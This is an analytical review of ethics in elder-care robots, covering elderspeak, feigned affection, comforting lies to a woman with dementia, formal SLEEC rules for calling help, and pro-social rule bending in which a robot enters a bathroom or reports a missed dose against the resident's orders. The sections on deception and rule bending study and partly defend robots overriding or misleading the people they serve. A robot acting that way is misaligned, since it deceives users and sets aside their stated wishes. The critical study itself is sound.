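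A classifier trained on conversations rated by older people could improve on the word lists. It could learn which combinations of words and voice cause offence, and with enough context it could distinguish a card game from a reminder. But it would predict an average listener's reaction, and individual reactions vary. Even for neutral clips, the ratings in Shaw, Ward and Weimar's study had a standard deviation of about one point on a five-point scale. The raters also heard staff talking to somebody else, which may be less annoying than being the person addressed.

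Nora can tell the robot, "Don't call me sweetie." That preference is exact, the robot can check its own words against it, and a reviewer can search the log, so it passes all three tests. Another user may like being called "love" and should be able to allow it. Few people could list every phrase that would annoy them, so it makes sense to keep the classifier but let stated preferences override it.

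### Feigned affection

"I missed you, Nora" contains no elderspeak, but it is false. In 2006, Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow made an influential objection to this kind of robot companionship. They argued that people want others to care about them, and that merely believing somebody cares is not enough. A robot can't care, so a lonely woman who is comforted by its affection is mistaken. Her pleasure may be real, but she lacks the companionship she thinks she has, and the people who encourage her mistake don't treat her with respect.

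One reply is that most users know the robot is a machine and enjoy its warmth much as they would enjoy a character in a play. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, a long-term field study with older adults, 79% of participants said that a robot with deliberately mild emotional behaviour was not deceptive. The other 21% all had medium or high scores for attachment to the robot. The 79% figure supports the reply less than it seems to, because a person who was completely deceived would also say that the robot wasn't deceptive.

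Other researchers reply that a show of feeling isn't deceptive if the robot is consistent and its design gives people accurate expectations of what it can do. This is reasonable for someone who can form and remember those expectations, but it doesn't help a person with dementia who is surprised by the robot every morning.

People who defend using potentially deceptive robots in dementia care usually appeal to well-being. In *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*, care professionals and managers paid more attention to what robot pets did for residents than to whether the pets deceived them. Some went along with residents who talked about the robot as a real animal. These staff know the residents well, but calm residents also make their work easier. A doctor interviewed for *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* was less comfortable, and worried that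 using robots somehow meant deceiving people.

Sparrow and Sparrow's objection seems right about people who believe the robot's affection is real, but it doesn't apply to those who know it isn't. Even so, designers have good reason to leave out claims about feelings. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations* cites a concern that some older adults may fear their robot will forget them while they are away from home. Someone who put off going into hospital for that reason could come to serious harm. "Welcome back, Nora" is as friendly as "I missed you" but makes no claim about the robot's feelings. If Nora asks whether the robot cares about her, it should say it can't.

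### Comforting falsehoods

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked 498 people to each judge one of three stories about a deceptive robot. In the first, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her robot when her husband Steven will be home. He died about three years ago, but the robot tells her he will be home soon. In the second, a cleaning robot in a holiday home secretly films a guest. In the third, a robot in a shop complains that it will be sore after carrying a couch, and a worried colleague tells it to stop.

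| Story | Approval (−100 to 100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Called it unjustifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about Maria's husband | 22.7 | 62.4 | 10 of 169 |
| Secret filming | −74.6 | 78.3 | 58 of 161 |
| Pretended soreness | −39.3 | 60.4 | 38 of 166 |

Participants found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the pretended soreness, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the pretence. Most of those who justified the lie said it prevented harm or spared Maria's feelings. But approval varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points.

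The experiment provides weaker evidence about feigned affection than about lies. The soreness story takes place in a shop, and the robot's complaint creates some work for a colleague. People might be more tolerant of a robot that says "I missed you" to a lonely woman in her kitchen. In Maria's story, the robot also has few alternatives to lying. According to the story, it has to answer, she will probably ask again if it doesn't, and it can't consult her doctor every time. Participants never considered whether the robot could change the subject, or what happens when Maria spends the evening waiting for Steven.

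People may also judge differently when they imagine being deceived themselves. In *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked 825 American adults to imagine having dementia and say how comfortable they would be if their main supporter let them believe that an artificial companion was a real human. About 69% were uncomfortable, as were 73% of those aged 65 or over. The two results don't contradict each other, because believing that a robot is human is different from believing that a dead husband is on his way home. But Rosero and colleagues' participants were 37 on average and were judging what a robot should say to somebody else, so their approval doesn't show that Maria would have wanted the lie.

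A rule against lying is easy to write. If *K* is the set of facts the robot has stored, it becomes:

$$\text{assert}(p)\rightarrow K\nvdash\neg p$$

The robot may assert *p* only if its stored facts don't imply that *p* is false. "Steven will be home soon" breaks this rule, because the robot has a record of his death. "Steven isn't here at the moment" follows the rule but would mislead Maria almost as badly. A rule against deception would have to refer to what she will believe after hearing the sentence, which the robot can't observe or record in a log.

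The robot could instead say, "You're thinking about Steven. How did you two meet?" This doesn't tell Maria that he is alive, and it gives her a chance to talk about him. It seems worth trying before any lie, though she may still ask whether he is dead. Someone who knows her should decide in advance how the robot will answer, and ideally Maria would have said what she wanted while she still could.

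## Can norms of care be written as checkable rules?

Once someone has decided how the robot should answer Maria, they still have to write that decision in a form its software can apply. Formal logic is exact enough, but few carers can read it, and mistakes in it are easy to miss. For example, in the formula for reporting falls, "once agrees" looked right but stayed true after Nora had changed her mind. Researchers at the University of York and their partners have developed a simpler language in which lawyers, ethicists and engineers can write norms together, along with software that looks for mistakes. They call the results SLEEC rules because each expresses a social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norm.

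### From a principle to a draft rule

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a care robot that normally asks the user for consent before it calls a human operator. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes the five-stage process for turning such a norm into a rule.

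First, a group lists the principles that matter where the robot will work. The group should include users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers. Townsend and colleagues start from Ross's duties, as the Andersons did, and add principles from law, professional codes and custom. They don't rank the principles in advance. For the call to the operator, the relevant principles are autonomy, preventing harm and privacy.

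Second, roboticists list what the robot can do, and the group looks for a concrete "proxy" to stand in for each principle. A robot can't detect autonomy, but it can ask a question and recognise a "yes", so Nora's agreement stands in for her autonomy. In the first draft of the rule, when Nora needs help, the robot asks her permission and then calls the operator.

Third, the group looks for ways the draft could go wrong. Nora may be unconscious and unable to give permission. She may also be half dressed when the operator's camera view opens, which is one reason the robot in Townsend and colleagues' example can make voice-only calls. Fourth, where two principles conflict, the group decides which matters more in that situation. Fifth, it writes the decision into the rule as a defeater, a circumstance, introduced by "unless", in which the rule does not apply or a different response is required.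 Each new defeater can cause problems of its own, so the group repeats the process from the third stage until another round seems unlikely to improve the rule.

Townsend and colleagues work through the process with a robot that helps people dress and can also open the curtains. In the first draft, it opens them whenever the user asks. Passers-by might then see her, so the group adds an exception that the robot refuses, and explains why, if she is undressed. The refusal might upset her, so they add a second exception that the robot opens the curtains anyway if she is highly distressed.

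The example clearly shows how defeaters build up, but the rule is questionable because it protects Nora's privacy against her own wishes. If she wants daylight while she looks for her blouse, the robot refuses her calm request and grants it only once she is upset enough. It could instead ask, "You aren't dressed yet. Shall I still open them?" Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that the refusal reduces her autonomy somewhat. They leave such trade-offs to the people writing the rules, so another group could follow the same process and reach a different answer.

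### The form of a rule

The rule language has two kinds of basic term. Events happen at a particular moment and start with a capital letter. Measures are facts that the robot can look up whenever it needs them, and they start with a small letter. A rule names an event that triggers it and the response the robot must give, often with a time limit, and may add defeaters. The norm about calling an operator could look like this:

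```
Ask    when HelpNeeded then AskPermission within 1 minutes

Call   when QuestionClosed then CallOperator within 2 minutes
       unless (not userAgrees) then not CallOperator within 30 minutes
       unless (not userResponsive) then CallOperator within 2 minutes
```

`QuestionClosed` happens when Nora answers, or after thirty seconds if she doesn't. If she agrees, the robot calls within two minutes. If she says no, it must not call for thirty minutes. If she doesn't answer, the second exception overrides the first and the robot calls.

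The English sentence left most of these choices open, such as how long a "no" lasts. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) requires a time limit on every prohibition, because a prohibition without one would disable the action for good. Triggering the second rule with the question itself, a natural choice, would make the software check Nora's answer before she had time to give one.

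Time limits can also matter ethically. Getir Yaman and colleagues give the example of a firefighting drone that must sound an alarm within two seconds of starting to film near a person, because a later warning would come after it had invaded the person's privacy. The language also has an "otherwise" clause for responses that don't happen in time. Nora's robot might use it to call her son if the operator can't be reached. The lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists who helped design the language preferred "unless" to the "if, then, else" of ordinary programming, because they found it made rules with several exceptions easier to read.

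"Unless" is less simple than it looks. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, point out that "open the curtains unless she is undressed" tells the robot what to do if she is dressed, but strictly leaves open what it should do if she isn't. People hear a prohibition that isn't part of the sentence's meaning. The longer phrase "unless she is undressed, in which case" fills the gap. Troquard and colleagues translate the full curtain rule into three ordinary logical statements:

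$$\begin{aligned}&a\land d\rightarrow o\\&a\land\neg d\land\neg h\rightarrow n\land s\\&a\land\neg d\land h\rightarrow o\end{aligned}$$

Here *a* means that the user asks for the curtains to be open, *d* that she is dressed and *h* that she is highly distressed. The robot has to sense all three. The other letters stand for its obligations to open the curtains (*o*), not to open them (*n*) and to explain why (*s*). Once the robot has values for *a*, *d* and *h*, standard software can work out what it ought to do.

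### Rules for a robot in the kitchen

The fullest example of these rules in home care comes from ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction). The project used TIAGo, a mobile robot with an arm, to help a person with mild physical and cognitive impairments cook a simple pasta dish. The robot fetches ingredients, reminds the user of the next step and calls for help after a fall or a fire. Calinescu and colleagues report that the project chose these tasks with potential users and their carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center in Barcelona.

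The Normative Requirements Repository's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)* lists four people who wrote the rules: a computer scientist, an engineer, a specialist in social and moral psychology, and a specialist in moral psychology and law. The list includes no user, carer or nurse. The computer scientist wrote the rule about falls, although it is labelled "ethical" and "legal".

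The Normative Requirements Repository gives 33 rules in their original form. These are some of them in plain English:

| When | The robot must |
|---|---|
| It is time for a meal | Tell the user within ten minutes, or remind her later if she is busy |
| Too long has passed since the last meal | Inform her caregiver and suggest something to eat |
| She wants to cook | Let her, but step in safely if there is a hazard or a high risk |
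| She changes her mind | Change its plan, unless the risk is high |
| It gives cooking instructions | Use "we" and offer to repeat them |
| It finds her on the floor | Call emergency services, unless she does not assent |
| The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency services within five minutes, unless she has turned the alarm off and it stays off |

Most of these rules are sensible, and several protect the user's control over her own kitchen. But it is hard to tell from a list what happens when two rules apply at once.

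### Conflicts, gaps and redundant rules

In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024), Feng, Townsend and colleagues present a tool that translates a set of rules into logic and searches for a sequence of events that would satisfy all of them. If no such sequence exists for some situation, the rules conflict. The people writing the rules can also list "concerns", outcomes the rules should prevent, and "purposes", things the robot must still be able to do. The tool then looks for rules that allow a concern or block a purpose. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a later version, in which the rule writers choose which checks to run and get a readable diagnosis that highlights the cause of each problem. Feng and colleagues report 62 problems in nine case studies with 233 rules, including ALMI's.

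Some conflicts are easy to see. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes "vacuous" conflicts, in which triggering a rule always leads to breaking another. Others occur only in particular circumstances. Calinescu and colleagues show one of these with a simplified version of two ALMI rules:

- **R2:** if the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call for emergency support within two minutes.
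- **R3:** if the robot finds someone on the floor, it must make the same call within four minutes. If she does not assent, it must not call at all during those four minutes.

Suppose Nora falls at noon and tells the robot not to call anyone. R3 forbids a call until 12:04. If the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01, R2 requires a call by 12:03, so the robot has to break one of the rules. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which works because an alarm at or after noon always leaves time for a call after 12:01.

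The short limit also means that Nora's refusal has almost no effect. From 12:01 the rule no longer forbids a call, so a robot that waited sixty-one seconds and then rang for an ambulance would comply. Most people would probably prefer a longer ban that a fire could lift. When Calinescu and colleagues describe how the rules would work on the running robot, they give the smoke alarm priority over the ban, so the short limit seems unnecessary.

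A worse fault in R3 is that it forbids the robot to call for help when the person is unconscious, because she can't assent. A check for conflicts between rules won't reveal this, because no other rule requires the robot to call. But when the tool checks the rules against the robot's purpose, it finds that the robot can never call emergency services for someone who is lying on the floor and not responding. The revised rule forbids the call only if she is responsive and doesn't assent. To follow it, the robot needs a new way to tell whether she is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether she reacts.

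Even people who know the rule well can lose the condition that covers an unconscious person when they paraphrase the rule in ordinary language. Calinescu and colleagues later summarise the revised rule as preventing a call unless the person assents or a more urgent rule applies. A robot programmed from that summary would again fail to call for help when someone has fallen and is unconscious, whereas the longer, clumsier formal version covers that case.

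ALMI's smoke alarm rule allowed five minutes for the call, but the writers had listed a delay of more than two minutes as a concern. The check exposed the mismatch, and they added a second rule with a two-minute limit. This made the original rule redundant, since a robot that calls within two minutes has also called within five. The redundancy does no immediate harm, but if somebody later changes one limit and forgets the other, nobody will know which the writers intended.

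### The corrected fall rule

ALMI's full rule set corrects the fall rule differently, by replacing it with three new rules. When the robot finds someone on the floor, it asks whether to call for help. If the person does not assent, the robot must not call emergency services or inform the caregiver.

Requiring the robot to ask first is an improvement, because the original rule mentioned Nora's assent but never required the robot to seek it. The ban on telling the caregiver also stops the robot from getting round her refusal. But the corrected rules no longer require a call after a fall. A robot that asks Nora, hears "yes, please" and then doesn't call breaks none of the three rules. If she is unconscious, she does not assent, so the plain English version of the correction forbids the robot to tell anyone.

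The writers listed calling emergency services for a person on the floor as one of the robot's purposes. But a purpose only has to remain possible, so a robot that is allowed to call when the person agrees meets it even if it never calls. A concern about a person who wants help and doesn't get it would have exposed the gap. The tool can find situations the rules don't cover only if someone has described the bad outcome.

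One concern came close, describing a robot that fails to call for help when the person on the floor is busy and the risk is high. The writers judged it spurious and deleted it. They may have wanted the robot to respect her refusal even then, which is a defensible view, though the older people in the ACCOMPANY focus groups were uncomfortable with a robot that would never call for help. The software could detect only that the concern conflicted with the rules, so the writers had to decide which was wrong.

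### Checking the robot's design against the rules

Getir Yaman and colleagues' framework can check whether rules are consistent with each other and whether a model of the robot obeys them. Their software translates each rule into tock-CSP, a mathematical notation that describes a system by the sequences of events it can go through, with an event called "tock" marking each unit of time. A program called FDR then compares the rules in pairs to find conflicts and redundancies. It can also search the robot model for sequences of events that the rules forbid.

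Engineers can write that model directly in tock-CSP, but this takes special training. They can also draw the robot's control software as a diagram in a language called RoboChart and have a tool translate it. Getir Yaman and colleagues chose tock-CSP so that they could use one notation to check both the rules and the robot. They applied the framework to the firefighting drone and a dressing robot, using rules that lawyers and ethicists had helped to identify. These two case studies show that engineers can use the method to get from rules to a design, but they do not show how either machine would behave around people.

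Calinescu and colleagues give an example of what the check can catch. In one possible ALMI design, engineers have mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before it deals with an emergency. The software reports a sequence of events in which this breaks the fall rule. In outline:

1. The robot tells the user that it is time to eat and starts fetching ingredients.
2. The user falls.
3. Three minutes pass before the robot abandons the ingredients.
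4. Two more minutes pass before it establishes that she wants help and makes the call.

Five minutes have passed, and the rule allows four. Each step looks reasonable by itself, and a tester who only tried falls while the robot was idle would miss the delay. The model checker finds it because it searches every sequence the model allows. The engineers can then trace the delay to a particular design decision.

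The guarantee applies only to the model, though. If the diagram gives the robot one minute to put down a saucepan and the real arm takes three, the proof doesn't cover the robot in Nora's kitchen. The RoboChart tools can generate the robot's code automatically from the checked diagram, which removes some opportunities for error but doesn't correct a wrong assumption about the arm's speed, so someone still has to test the finished machine. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026), a tutorial for engineers, takes a dressing robot through the whole sequence, from gathering the norms to checking the software design.

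### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

A robot can also consult the rules while it is acting. Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, note that few researchers have worked on this step. In their approach, each exception in a rule becomes a separate version of the robot's behaviour, and the software switches versions as circumstances change. Their curtain rule differs slightly from the original because the robot warns the distressed user before it opens the curtains. Programmers could add this warning by rewriting one version without changing the others.

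*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes SLEEC@run.time, a system that uses an ethical governor and runs alongside the robot's ordinary software. It monitors the robot's readings, works out which rules apply and sends the robot any resulting tasks, which override what it had planned. Since the rules are in a separate file, people can change them without rebuilding the robot.

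De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules on exercise, meals and the sharing of medical data for a robot in a rehabilitation centre for people with diabetes. They list in a table which principles each clause serves and which it sacrifices. Refusing a patient food between meals, for example, counts against both autonomy and dignity. Four experts reviewed the rules and suggested changes, including a rule for patients who complain of being tired. All four were academics in computer science and related fields who had published on SLEEC rules, so they were better placed to spot a badly formed rule than one a nurse would find strange.

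The researchers then ran 750 test cases with random combinations of conditions. The system chose the expected response every time and took 76 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for nearly anything a care robot does. They simulated the robot's perception so that sensor errors wouldn't affect the results. The test therefore measured whether the software correctly applied the rules to the facts it was given.

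One of the mealtime rules shows how little that can guarantee. If the patient isn't ready to eat, the robot reminds her, with three exceptions in this order:

- unless she is asleep, in which case it gently wakes her, or alerts a nurse if it can't do so within five minutes
- unless she is in REM sleep, in which case it lets her sleep and informs a nurse
- unless she is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), in which case it alerts a nurse

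In De Sanctis and colleagues' translation into logic, an exception counts only if all the earlier ones hold too, although most readers would take the last exception to cover any patient at risk. If the patient is awake, the first exception fails and the software never reaches the last one. A diabetic patient who is awake, late for lunch and at risk of hypoglycaemia therefore gets a reminder to eat. Under this rule, the nurse hears about the risk only if the patient is also in REM sleep.

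For a similar rule about exercise, De Sanctis and colleagues defend this ordering as a way to keep the robot's reactions proportionate, and they say that its ordinary programming should deal with severe physical problems. The robot can also alert staff when a patient's readings are abnormal, so she might still get help. But the 750 tests could not have revealed the problem, because the researchers worked out the expected responses from the same reading of "unless". In Calinescu and colleagues' reading, the last true exception in a chain decides the response, whether or not the earlier ones are true, so a robot following the same rule would send for a nurse. Anyone who moves a rule from one tool to another should check which reading each tool uses.

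### Consistent rules can still be wrong

These tools check rules against each other, against the concerns and purposes that people have listed, and against a model of the robot, but they don't check whether a rule is good. ALMI's rule about using "we" in cooking instructions is the clearest example. Its writers listed failing to say "we" as a concern about autonomy, presumably because the word sounds cooperative, and the rule addresses that concern. But the rule also requires a form of elderspeak, such as "Now we drain our pasta." It may insult the user even though it passes all three tests: it is exact, a robot can easily follow it, and a log would show that it had.

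The rule about missed meals contains a more ordinary mistake. It sets the longest acceptable gap between meals at 28,800, which makes sense only in seconds and equals eight hours. Another rule has the robot check the time whenever food preparation starts. If Nora has supper at seven in the evening and starts making breakfast at eight, thirteen hours have passed. Unless the software leaves out the night, the robot must inform her caregiver every morning and suggest a snack. The rules don't contradict each other, but anyone with even brief experience of caring for an older person would have noticed the problem.

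The tools also rely on the robot's readings being correct. Getir Yaman and colleagues define a measure as a question whose answer is always immediately available. That definition suits a thermometer reading, but they also expect robots to infer distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. Similarly, the value of `humanAssents` has to come from what a microphone picks up in a kitchen. If the robot mishears Nora, it can follow every rule and still call an ambulance she doesn't want.

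Consent also raises a problem of timing. Calinescu and colleagues note that a person's consent may need renewing only every few days or weeks, while a robot updates its readings many times a second. Somebody has to decide how long consent remains valid and when the robot should ask again. Calinescu and colleagues also accept that rules written before a robot goes into use can't anticipate each user's preferences. Rewriting the rules in the home would help, but it could undo the guarantees from earlier checks. Letting the robot set a rule aside when past cases suggest it should would carry the same risk.

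Calinescu and colleagues say a project should stop if the rules need an ability that the robot can't have, or if the people writing them can't agree, and they count stopping as a good outcome. By that standard, a robot that can't reliably tell Nora's silence from unconsciousness shouldn't be deployed with the revised fall rule. This is hard to accept for someone who lives alone, because without the robot nobody may notice that she has fallen. A simpler rule might suit her better. If the robot can't tell whether she is refusing or unable to answer, it would call someone she has chosen. This would lead to some unwanted calls, and she could decide beforehand whether to accept that.

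## Can a robot know when to break a rule?

People who write rules for a robot can add exceptions only for situations they have thought of. A human carer can set a rule aside when something unexpected happens, and some researchers want robots to have a similar ability. Their main test is the bathroom dilemma, in which a woman called Nora tells her monitoring robot to stay out of the bathroom, goes in, and doesn't come out by the expected time. She may have fallen, and could lie on the floor for hours if the robot obeys, but she may also just be reading in the bath, in which case going in would invade her privacy.

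### Predicting the outcome

A robot could decide whether to disobey by predicting what will happen if it obeys. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, describe an "ethical layer" that does this. About once a second, it lists places the robot could go, simulates going to each and scores the results. If the best score is more than 0.2 above the worst, the layer replaces the robot's current goal with the best-scoring place.

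Four experiments used two Nao robots, an ethical robot and one that played the human. The ethical robot followed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which rank human safety above obedience and obedience above the robot's own safety. In the last experiment, the "human" ordered the robot to go to one spot and then walked towards a dangerous one. The robot disobeyed, blocked the way, and carried out the order once the danger had passed.

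The researchers had already ranked safety above obedience, so the robot did not have to judge whether disobedience was right. It also had the location of the dangerous spot, and overhead cameras tracked everyone's position. In a home, blocking someone's way is a form of physical restraint, which respondents to Vanderelst and Willems's survey rejected.

Vanderelst and Winfield think their method could handle refused medicine, because a health worker could tell the robot how much harm a missed dose would do. No one can give the robot a similar estimate for the bathroom, because the outcome of waiting depends on whether Nora has already fallen. The robot would have to guess that before it could simulate anything.

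### A governor that can set rules aside

Ramanayake and Nallur's governor relies on human judgements of similar situations. They take the idea of pro-social rule bending (PSRB) from Morrison's research on why people break rules at work. For example, a lecturer bends a rule in this sense when she waives the penalty on a late essay for a student whose father has just died.

To study when people break rules, Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur (2021), in *Immune Moral Models?*, asked participants whether to follow a rule that reserved COVID-19 vaccines for a high-risk group, or to give a few doses to social influencers, which might do more good. The answers varied with the expected benefits and harms, but neither strict rule-following nor maximising the total benefit fully explained them. In *A Virtuous Care-Robot?*, Ramanayake and Nallur conclude that a robot should bend a rule only when the expected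 gain is large and the harm is small. This is sensible, but the vaccine study can't show how large a gain would justify a robot opening a bathroom door.

Ramanayake and Nallur (2023), in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, describe how the governor works, in four steps:

1. A rule checker marks each action the robot is considering as permitted or forbidden.
2. A set of utility functions, formulas that give each action a number for how well it serves a value, scores the action on autonomy, well-being and, in the bathroom robot, availability.
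3. A program searches a store of past cases for the most similar ones and returns the experts' opinion of the action, along with the value they had in mind.
4. If the rules and the experts disagree, an evaluator decides whether the robot's "character" allows it to side with the experts.

The search in the third step uses the three nearest cases. A case at distance *d* gets 1/*d* votes, except that any case within 0.2 gets 5. Suppose the nearest case, at distance 0.1, favours staying out of the bathroom, while cases at 0.4 and 0.5 favour going in. Staying out wins by 5 votes to 4.5. If the case at 0.4 were at 0.3 instead, going in would win by about 5.3 to 5. Small differences in how the program measures similarity can therefore change the advice.

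The character settings are numbers from 1 to 10, one for each value. For the later reminder robot, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) publish the thresholds that these settings produce. When the experts favour an action that the rules forbid, the robot may take it only if

$$U_{\text{goal}}\ge\frac{10-C_{\text{goal}}}{10}\quad\text{and}\quad U_{\text{other}}\ge\frac{C_{\text{other}}-10}{10}$$

Here *U* is the action's utility, *C* is the character setting, "goal" is the value the experts wanted to serve and "other" is any other value. A high setting for well-being makes it easier to bend a rule for the sake of well-being, and a high setting for autonomy limits how much autonomy the robot may sacrifice in the process. The reminder robot also has a setting *r* for its willingness to take risks. It may accept a risk of up to

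$$\frac{e^{r/4.17}-1}{10}$$

This is about 0.23 when *r* is 5 and 1 when *r* is 10, so a robot set halfway along the scale accepts less than a quarter of the maximum risk.

For the bathroom robot, Ramanayake and Nallur set well-being to 9 and autonomy to 3. If that robot used the same thresholds, it could enter against orders only if entering scored at least 0.1 on well-being and at least −0.7 on autonomy. Entering scores 0.7 on well-being and exactly −0.7 on autonomy, so it only just qualifies. With autonomy set to 4, the robot would never enter against orders, however long Nora had been there and whatever the experts thought. Someone who made that one-point change might expect it to alter the robot's manner slightly, but it could cause the robot to leave Nora on the floor.

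### Five visits to the bathroom

Ramanayake and Nallur tested the bathroom robot in a simulated home, a 13-by-13 grid in which each step lasts 30 seconds. The robot can see three squares in each direction but not through walls. It follows the resident and records her daily activities so that others can look for signs of cognitive problems. She spends an average of ten minutes in the bathroom, with a standard deviation of five. The robot can wait outside, go in or go to its charger.

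The study compared three versions of the robot. If the resident bans the rule-follower from a room, it must stay out until she lifts the ban. It must also move away when she tells it to, and it may not charge when its battery is above 25%. The utility-maximiser ignores these rules and chooses the action with the best combined score. The PSRB agent starts from the rules but can override them through the governor. Utilities run from about −1 to 1. For autonomy, obeying an instruction scores 1, acting without an instruction scores 0, disobeying scores −0.7, and physically restraining the resident scores −1.

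| Case | Rule-follower | Utility-maximiser | PSRB agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary ten-minute visit | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| 2. She never comes out | Stays out | Enters at step 271 | Enters at step 43 |
| 3. She takes twenty minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Enters at step 43 |
| 4. Ten-minute visit, battery at 8% | Charges at step 26 | Charges at step 1, returns at 9, charges at 36, returns at 44 | Charges at step 26, returns at 47 |
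| 5. Ten-minute visit, three past emergencies | Stays out | Enters at step 82 | Enters at step 23 |

The steps include the resident's walk to the bathroom. Ramanayake and Nallur put step 43 at roughly the average length of a visit plus one standard deviation, or about fifteen minutes after she went in. In the second case, the utility-maximiser therefore waits about two hours, and the rule-follower waits indefinitely. This is the strongest result for the PSRB agent.

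In the third case, the resident is just slow, and the PSRB agent walks in on her for no benefit. Ramanayake and Nallur say that the other two robots did better here. But at step 43 the PSRB agent has the same information as in the second case, so it must enter in both or neither. If the lengths of her bathroom visits follow a bell curve, about one in six lasts more than fifteen minutes, so a woman who goes six times a day would find the robot beside her about once a day.

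The fourth case concerns availability, which scores 1 when the battery is full, 0 at 10% and −1 when it is empty. The utility-maximiser leaves for its charger at once, while the PSRB agent stays near the resident longer. Ramanayake and Nallur praise it for staying despite the stored cases, which favoured charging from step 13. However, it had only about 3% of its battery remaining when it left, so it risked running out of power and being unable to check on the resident.

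The fifth case is harder to interpret. The PSRB agent enters about five minutes after the resident does, half the length of her average visit. Ramanayake and Nallur treat this as a proper response to her history of injuries in the bathroom. But according to their table she was there for only ten minutes, so she came out safely and the robot didn't need to go in. The same table shows the utility-maximiser entering at step 82, long after she should have left. Either she stayed longer in that simulation or the table contains an error.

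### Checking the well-being formula

The robot's estimate of Nora's well-being while she is out of sight depends on this formula:

$$W=\frac{2}{1+e^{h(1-t)(T-(\bar T+\sigma))/2}}-1,\qquad t=\frac{1}{1+e^{p-2}}$$

*T* is the number of steps since the robot last saw her, $\bar T$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of her visits, *p* is the number of past emergencies and *h* is a health score from 0 to 1. With an average of 20 steps and a standard deviation of 10, *W* reaches 0 at 30 steps, or fifteen minutes, for everybody. *p* and *h* change only how steeply it falls.

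The value of 1 − *t* is about 0.12 for a resident with no past emergencies, so her score falls gradually, and about 0.73 for a resident with three, so her score falls steeply at around fifteen minutes. The last column below shows a resident with no past emergencies and half the normal health score.

| Time out of sight | No emergencies, *h* = 1 | Three emergencies, *h* = 1 | No emergencies, *h* = 0.5 |
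|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 15 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 minutes | −0.29 | −0.95 | −0.15 |
| 30 minutes | −0.71 | −1.00 | −0.42 |

A history of emergencies lowers the woman's calculated well-being after fifteen minutes, as it should, but raises it before then. At ten minutes, her score is 0.95, compared with 0.29 for a woman who has never had an accident. *W* was almost exactly 1 when the PSRB agent went in after about five minutes in the fifth case, so the advice to enter must have come from the stored cases rather than from low well-being.

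The health score has the reverse problem. The normal resident has a score of 1, which suggests that higher means healthier. If so, poor health lowers her estimated well-being during the first fifteen minutes, as it should, but raises it afterwards. At thirty minutes, the less healthy woman scores −0.42 and the healthier one −0.71. A woman with a health score of 0 would score 0 for well-being even if she had been missing all night. If 1 instead meant the worst possible health, the formula would work for times after fifteen minutes, but the resident described as normal would then have the worst possible health.

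Moving the fifteen-minute mark would fix both faults. It could be eight minutes for someone who is frail or has fallen before, and stay at fifteen for everyone else. Ramanayake and Nallur created these functions for their simulator and say that a real robot would need more accurate ones.

The formulas also explain why the utility-maximiser took so long to enter. It adds the scores for autonomy and well-being to a weighted score for availability, then divides by three. Availability is the same whether it waits or enters, so only autonomy and well-being affect the choice. Entering always scores 0.7 for well-being and −0.7 for disobedience, which add up to 0. Waiting scores 1 for obedience plus *W*, and because *W* never quite falls to −1, the total stays above 0.

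So the utility-maximiser should never go in, according to its own formulas. It probably entered at step 271 because the totals had come within about three millionths of each other and the program treated them as equal, so the robot defaulted to following the resident. The similarly small gap at step 82 in the fifth case fits this explanation. If obeying had earned 0.5 instead of 1, the same robot would have gone in after about 24 minutes. Its two-hour wait is therefore poor evidence against weighing consequences in general.

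### Bending a rule or writing a better one

Ramanayake and Nallur also put the rule-follower at a disadvantage by deliberately giving it incomplete rules. They argue, correctly, that nobody can write complete rules for a complex environment, but this gap is obvious. A SLEEC rule could require the robot to stay out unless she has been inside for fifteen minutes. A rule-follower with that exception would have entered in the second and third cases at about the same time as the PSRB agent. The experiment shows that a robot with a bad rule needs some way around it, but it doesn't compare rule bending with better rules.

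Both robots would do better with more options. A human carer would probably knock, call through the door or fetch a care worker before walking in uninvited, but the robots can't do any of these. The simulated robot accepts an instruction only when it can see the person giving it. If Nora calls out from the bath that she is fine, the robot ignores her, even though her answer would settle the matter.

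### Four characters for a reminder robot

In the 2024 experiment, the robot faces the medication dilemma. The simulated resident snoozes the reminder, then acknowledges it without taking the medicine, and repeats this until the robot gives up. The robot can remind her again, record the missed dose and stop, or follow one of its rules and report the missed dose.

Ramanayake and Nallur give reporting the missed dose the same score as disobeying her. Recording it earns some autonomy points, because they assume she meant to miss the dose, and each follow-up after the first reminder loses more points than the last. The well-being score is a range of possible outcomes, which shifts down when the medicine matters more or she has missed more doses.

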